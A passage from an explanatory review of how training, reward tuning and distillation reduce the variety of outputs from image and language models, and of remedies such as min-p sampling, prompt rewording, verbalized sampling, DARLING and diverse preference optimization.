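| StyleGAN-XL, a tenth | 255 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Latent diffusion, all faces | 295 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Latent diffusion, half | 261 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Latent diffusion, a quarter | 170 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Less data led to less variety, but the sampling argument doesn't explain losses this large. The smallest ImageNet subset had 100,000 images. A program that picked from them at random would show about 18,100 different images in 20,000 draws, the largest sample in the study, so it should score only slightly below the real collection. StyleGAN-XL scored only a tenth as high as the real collection. Most of that loss must come from how the model learns from a small dataset. Farnia and colleagues note that the model didn't reproduce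 enough of its training images to recover their variety, and they say only that finite data can contribute to the gap.

Scores for a whole collection can also hide repetition within one prompt. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) measures variety among images with the same class label or caption, using a related score. On ImageNet, real images scored 54.2, the more recent diffusion model DiT-XL-2 scored 50.0, and ADM scored 22.5. ADM had the highest overall Vendi Score in the earlier comparison, perhaps because much of that score comes from differences between the 1,000 classes, which are set by the labels. With photo captions as prompts, SDXL scored 30.3, about three-quarters of the 40.5 for real photos.

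### Reward tuning and fast models

Developers also tune image generators with reinforcement learning, usually towards a reward model that predicts which pictures people will like. This creates the same pull towards high-scoring outputs as in text. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on FLUX.1-dev with 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, styles, layouts or kinds of lighting. Two of the tuning methods they tested were Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, and SRPO:

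| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Faces (lower is more varied) | Styles | Layouts | Lighting and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO, preference reward | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, with a reward for matching the prompt | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO, preference reward | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |

Tuning with Flow-GRPO on the preference reward alone removed three-quarters of the variety in style. The reward model tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures, and the tuned generator produced them even when the prompt specified something else. Adding a second reward for matching the prompt prevented much of the loss. SRPO increased variety on three of the four measures, but its pictures scored lower on the preference reward than the untuned model's, so it had not optimized strongly for that reward.

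These prompts explicitly call for different things, so a low score means the model didn't follow instructions. It doesn't show how similar the model's pictures would be if one prompt were repeated. Flow-GRPO's score also fell from 0.663 to 0.517 on a separate test of whether pictures contain the right objects. In this case, variety and adherence to the prompt declined together, whereas guidance improves one at the expense of the other. Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark alongside their own tuning method, which scored best on all four measures.

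In image generation, distillation usually means training a fast model to do in one to four steps what a slower model does in dozens. Its effect on variety depends on the method. In the test with cookies and suitcases, SDXL-LCM was almost as varied as SDXL, but SDXL-Turbo scored 0.36 on single prompts, compared with 0.46 for SDXL. Astolfi and colleagues also found a steep loss of variety with SDXL-Turbo. They attribute it to the model's adversarial training, which is similar to a GAN's.

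The effect of distillation is harder to isolate in 2026 models. FLUX.2 klein needs only four steps and produces very similar images, but Khanuja and colleagues didn't test an undistilled version. Qwen-Image-2512 is much slower, and its images varied even less, so few-step generation can't be the only cause of near-identical images.

Tuning an already distilled model with rewards seems especially risky. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, applied Flow-GRPO to SANA-Sprint, a fast distilled generator, using four steps per image. The rewards rose, but the images became much less varied and matched their prompts much less closely. One of the two rewards was for small image files, which favours plain pictures almost by definition. The other was a predicted aesthetic score, which is closer to what a developer might use.

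## Can variety be restored without losing quality?

Some variety can be restored without losing quality, at least in text. Models give more varied answers when people ask for several at once, or when developers reward distinct answers during training, often with little or no measured loss of quality. Changing the sampling settings helps less. However, automatic judges supplied most of the quality scores, and people have rated the results of only a few methods.

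### Sampling settings

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to restore variety, but it makes nonsense more likely and may not help much. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that answers to open-ended requests stayed similar even at high temperatures.

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, designed a cut-off called min-p to keep text coherent at such temperatures. If the most likely next token has probability $p_{\max}$, min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least

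$$p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is usually between 0.05 and 0.1. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows should end in "light", and the model gives that word a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 this falls to 34.4%, while "sunlight" rises to 8.1% and "water" to 3.4%. With a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.1, the threshold is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain. In a fantasy story where the most likely next word has a probability of only 11.9%, the threshold drops to 1.19% and many more words stay in.

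Like top-p, min-p can only remove options, so any extra variety has to come from the higher temperatures it makes usable. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, a small Mistral model at temperature 1.5 got 18.4% right with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. At temperature 0.7, it got about 35% right with either method, so raising the temperature roughly halved its accuracy even with min-p. *Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, describes both top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature.

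Nguyen and colleagues also reported that people preferred min-p for both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed those ratings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disputed this finding. The original analysis had left out the scores for sampling without a cut-off, a third of the total, and had pooled all the settings, including one with a badly chosen value for top-p. The critics compared min-p with top-p and with sampling without a cut-off, on quality and diversity, at three temperatures. After a correction for multiple tests, only one of the 12 differences was significant, and it was in quality. The min-p team then ran a second study with new participants, in which min-p scored higher than the alternatives only under conditions where its own scores were lower than elsewhere.

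Min-p's average was slightly higher in all 12 comparisons, so the ratings don't rule out a small benefit. They don't establish one either.

The dispute matters because Jiang and colleagues used min-p, at temperature 2, to test whether better sampling could reduce the Hivemind effect. The similarity of a model's answers still exceeded 0.8 in 61% of cases, compared with 79% under ordinary sampling. In their reanalysis of the Hivemind paper, Schaeffer and colleagues object that a method with no proven effect on diversity can't show what other methods would do. The objection is fair, although the share did fall by 18 points. The run changed the temperature and the cut-off together, so we can't tell which caused the fall, and nobody checked whether the more varied answers were good.

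### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested a different remedy, rewording the prompt, on the 15 models and 12 topics of their metaphor experiment. They chose five rewordings in advance: adding the word "creative", asking for something original that avoids clichés, asking the model to take inspiration from an unexpected domain, addressing it as a poet known for startling imagery, and telling it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

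All five made the embeddings more spread out on most measures. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the average effective rank within a model from 17.4 to 28.9. Length doesn't explain this, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

Effective rank counts the directions in which answers vary, and new wording can add directions without adding ideas. The team therefore had a language model sort the answers by core idea, with these results for the two strongest rewordings:

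| | Original prompt | Poet, or avoiding the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common idea, among sortable answers | 48% | 34–35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | about 4 |
| Answers that fitted no single idea | 20% | 39–45% |

The change in the effective number of ideas was not statistically significant. It is also hard to interpret because the sorting left out many more answers after rewording, as the last row shows, and those answers could contain the most original ideas or just vague imagery. The experiment shows that rewording makes the most common idea less dominant, but not that it gives a reader many more ideas. It didn't measure quality.

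Other evidence suggests that prompting for variety can reduce quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites two broad evaluations of such prompts. In both, gains in variety often came with worse answers.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, asks a model for several answers at once and a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The idea is that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution is most likely to produce a typical distribution, which can contain many jokes.

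Zhang and colleagues argue that this distribution resembles the one the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text (a KL divergence of 0.12). Repeated requests for a single state mostly produced California and Texas.

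In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by cosine distance. People noticed the difference too. For each kind of text, 30 raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

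Nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, but for poems and stories the probabilities mattered more.

The raters judged only variety, while another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored quality. The quality scores fell somewhat when models had to produce lists, with or without probabilities, but less for larger models. The larger models' scores improved in versions that let the model reason first or spread the answers over several turns.

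One of the team's experiments tested usefulness without a judge. They had models write 1,000 mathematics problems using different prompting methods, trained smaller models on the problems and gave those models standard tests. Average accuracy was 32.8% without this training. Training on problems requested one at a time, which were the least varied, lowered it to 30.6%, while problems requested in lists raised it to 34.3% and those from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

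Asking a model for more answers at once doesn't necessarily make different users' answers less alike. In the creative-writing tests, the 30 answers to each prompt came from requests for five at a time, and a model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers. Someone who reads all five gets more choice. But if everyone receives much the same five and picks the first, the answers people use will be as alike as before.

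Later tests have given mixed results. *CogGym* (2026), a set of experiments on human and machine cognition, supports asking for probabilities when the aim is to predict how people's answers vary. On text tasks, the distributions Gemini 3.1 Pro stated had a median divergence of 0.11 from people's answers, compared with 0.29 for ten separate answers from the same model. The gap is partly because ten answers are too few to match a broad distribution closely. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model asked for one travel destination at a time kept naming the same few, but it listed 34 or 35 when asked for a distribution.

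*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage for verbalized sampling over simply asking for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Asking for probabilities may therefore be unnecessary when a question has a list of short, correct answers.

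The probabilities that models state may also be inaccurate. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites evidence that they differ from the choices the models make. A program can avoid this mismatch by sampling from the stated list, but the list must then be accurate.

### Rewarding distinct answers

Training can change what a model does with an ordinary request. Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, modifies the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO so that an answer earns most when it is both good and unlike the others:

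1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A classifier trained on human judgements groups the answers that are equivalent in meaning.
3. Each answer gets a distinctness score, which is the share of the other seven answers that differ from it.
4. A reward model scores the answer's quality, and the program multiplies the two scores.
5. Training makes answers with an above-average product more likely and the rest less likely.

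Suppose a model writes six river metaphors, one thief metaphor and one piece of nonsense. With invented quality scores, the push that each answer receives (its reward minus the average) works out as follows:

| | Quality | Distinctness | Product | Push, quality only | Push, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each river | 0.8 | 2/7 | 0.23 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Thief | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.09 | +0.52 |
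| Nonsense | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.61 | −0.18 |

A reward based only on quality treats the river and thief metaphors equally, so nothing corrects the river's dominance. DARLING gives the thief a higher reward because it is more distinct. As river metaphors become rarer, their distinctness rises, which moves equally good ideas towards equal shares. Nonsense still gets a lower reward than good answers, but the gap is smaller than before, so the method depends on a reward model that gives bad answers low scores.

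Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from WildChat. They counted different answers with NoveltyBench and measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of a reference model:

| Version | Different answers out of ten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

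In a model with 70 billion parameters, GRPO reduced the number of different answers from 2.95 to 2.31, while DARLING raised it to 4.26 and again had the highest win rate. When the team varied the temperature and plotted variety against a reward model's quality score, DARLING scored higher than GRPO on both, so its extra variety doesn't require lower quality scores.

Some of the gain comes from a second change. GRPO normally divides each update by the spread of the rewards, which exaggerates tiny differences between similar answers. Li and colleagues removed this division. Rewarding distinctness alone gave only 3.35 different answers and removing the division alone gave 2.28, so the large effect required both changes.

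The evaluation is also partly circular, because the classifier used in training learned from the same human judgements as the one NoveltyBench uses for scoring. Nobody compared the finished models' answers. A published example shows why that might matter. A user wanted one suggestion for where to buy a leather wallet and said they didn't need the whole thought process. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, but each time it added several lines of unwanted reasons.

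The results also depend on how a developer defines distinctness. When the team rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, models working on math problems switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was.

The strongest evidence for DARLING comes from mathematics, because a program checks the answers. On four competition benchmarks, two Qwen models trained with the meaning-based reward solved 1.9 and 3.5 percentage points more of the problems on the first attempt than they did when trained with GRPO. Given 128 attempts, they solved 7.6 and 10.2 points more.

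### Choosing different pairs

A developer can also keep the DPO algorithm and change the training examples. DPO usually contrasts the best-scoring response with the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead contrasts the most unusual of the good responses with the most ordinary of the bad ones. A setting $\rho$ determines how far below the top score a response may fall and still count as good. At $\rho = 0$, the method is ordinary DPO.

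They tested it on requests for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At $\rho = 30\%$, the answers were 74.6% more diverse than after DPO, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", both models' answers had the same average quality score, but the DPO model's 16 answers contained 31 different words, while the new method's 16 contained 58. Across the test, the new method gave more variety than the alternatives at any given quality score.

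The advantage nearly disappeared in full stories. The team gave the five-word answers to an untrained Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each:

| Source of the five words | Different words in 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| New method, $\rho = 10\%$ | 737 | 0.1625 |
| New method, $\rho = 20\%$ | 784 | 0.1603 |
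| New method, $\rho = 50\%$ | 921 | 0.1528 |

The new method added only 2% more words when its quality was about the same as the untrained model's, and larger gains came with lower quality scores. Using the same model to write every story may have hidden some of the difference. All the quality scores come from a reward model, which could rate unusual stories too low.

### Matching a chosen distribution

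If developers know how varied the answers should be, they can train for that directly. Jo fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on survey questions with a loss that, as in pretraining, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target, here the share of people who chose each option. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance from people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. That is nearly as good as using people's answers to choose the best temperature for each question, and the trained model doesn't need those answers.

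Open-ended answers were harder. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. On new questions, the distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also lost much of its ability to write creatively. Training a model to match people on one task can therefore make it worse at another, at least when the model is this small.

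*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* corrected both repetitive and over-dispersed models, but its fine-tuning relied on many human answers. For most creative requests, nobody has a distribution of human answers to use as a target. Developers can instead change how DPO penalises departures from the reference model. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) found that the usual reverse-KL penalty typically gave the best alignment scores but reduced diversity, and that other penalties allowed a compromise between alignment and diversity.

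### Does it help to combine models?

Someone who can't retrain a model can still use several models, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this may not bring real diversity if the models had similar training. The gain depends on whether the models default to different outputs, like the assistant that always writes about a river and the one that always writes about a thief.

For the metaphors of Schaeffer and colleagues, the average distance was 0.191 between two answers from the same model and about 0.35 between answers from different models. With $m$ typical models, the pool's diversity would be

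$$Q_m = \frac{1}{m} \times 0.191 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) \times 0.35$$

This gives about 0.27 for two models, 0.32 for five and 0.34 for all fifteen. Adding a second model provides about half of the possible gain, and most of the others add little. As with other embedding scores, some of this gain probably comes from differences in format.

The benefit looks larger when measured by effective rank, but this measure doesn't compare the pool fairly with a single model. The pool contains 750 answers, while each model wrote only 50, which limits a single model's effective rank to 49. Rewording the prompt for the pooled models is a better test because the number of answers stays the same. The poet prompt raised the pool's effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2.

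Neither calculation helps when models share a favourite answer. Asking several assistants to name a tree, for example, will mostly produce the answer "oak". *No Single Best Model for Diversity* instead trains a program to choose a model for each prompt, because no single model gave the most varied answers for every prompt.

### Is the variety still in the model?

Researchers disagree about whether a finished model still has the variety it seems to have lost. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, only by changing how the model is used. Their main evidence is that the Olmo 3 Think model's answers mostly stayed alike when it skipped its visible reasoning. But this is only one way to change how a model is used, and it did make the model's stories slightly more varied.

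Zhang and colleagues tested the same question by changing the request. They had a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model continue poems after each stage of training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, ordinary requests scored 10.8%, or 24% of the base model's value, while verbalized sampling scored about 30%, or 67%. Changing the request therefore nearly tripled the diversity score without changing the weights. The remaining third may be a real loss, but some of it could be off-topic text from the base model that isn't worth recovering.

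The format of a request can affect the variety of a model's answers even when the content stays the same. Yun and colleagues found that the markers a chat program puts around each message to show who is speaking considerably reduce that variety. Training builds this tendency into the model's weights, but it also depends partly on the input.

The two sides also disagree about who should act. Jiang and colleagues want training to preserve variety by default, because most users won't choose sampling settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that providers can reword prompts without users seeing it, which is cheaper than retraining. They also point out that the Hivemind paper offers no evidence that training would work. Studies of DARLING and diverse preference optimisation do offer some, although mostly from automatic scores. To use hidden rewording, a provider would have to recognise which requests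 call for variety and leave questions with one right answer unchanged, which is also difficult.

Some newer methods train a model so that users can increase the variety of its outputs when they want to. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special tokens to select which of several modes the model answers in. *PRISM* (2026) also makes variety adjustable during sampling, and reports that this kept solutions varied during later reinforcement learning in mathematics and code.

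Preserving variety during training matters most for answers that would otherwise become extremely rare. Asking for five metaphors can recover the thief metaphor because the model still readily produces it. A correct proof that now appears once in a million attempts is much harder to recover. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature didn't restore the lost solutions.
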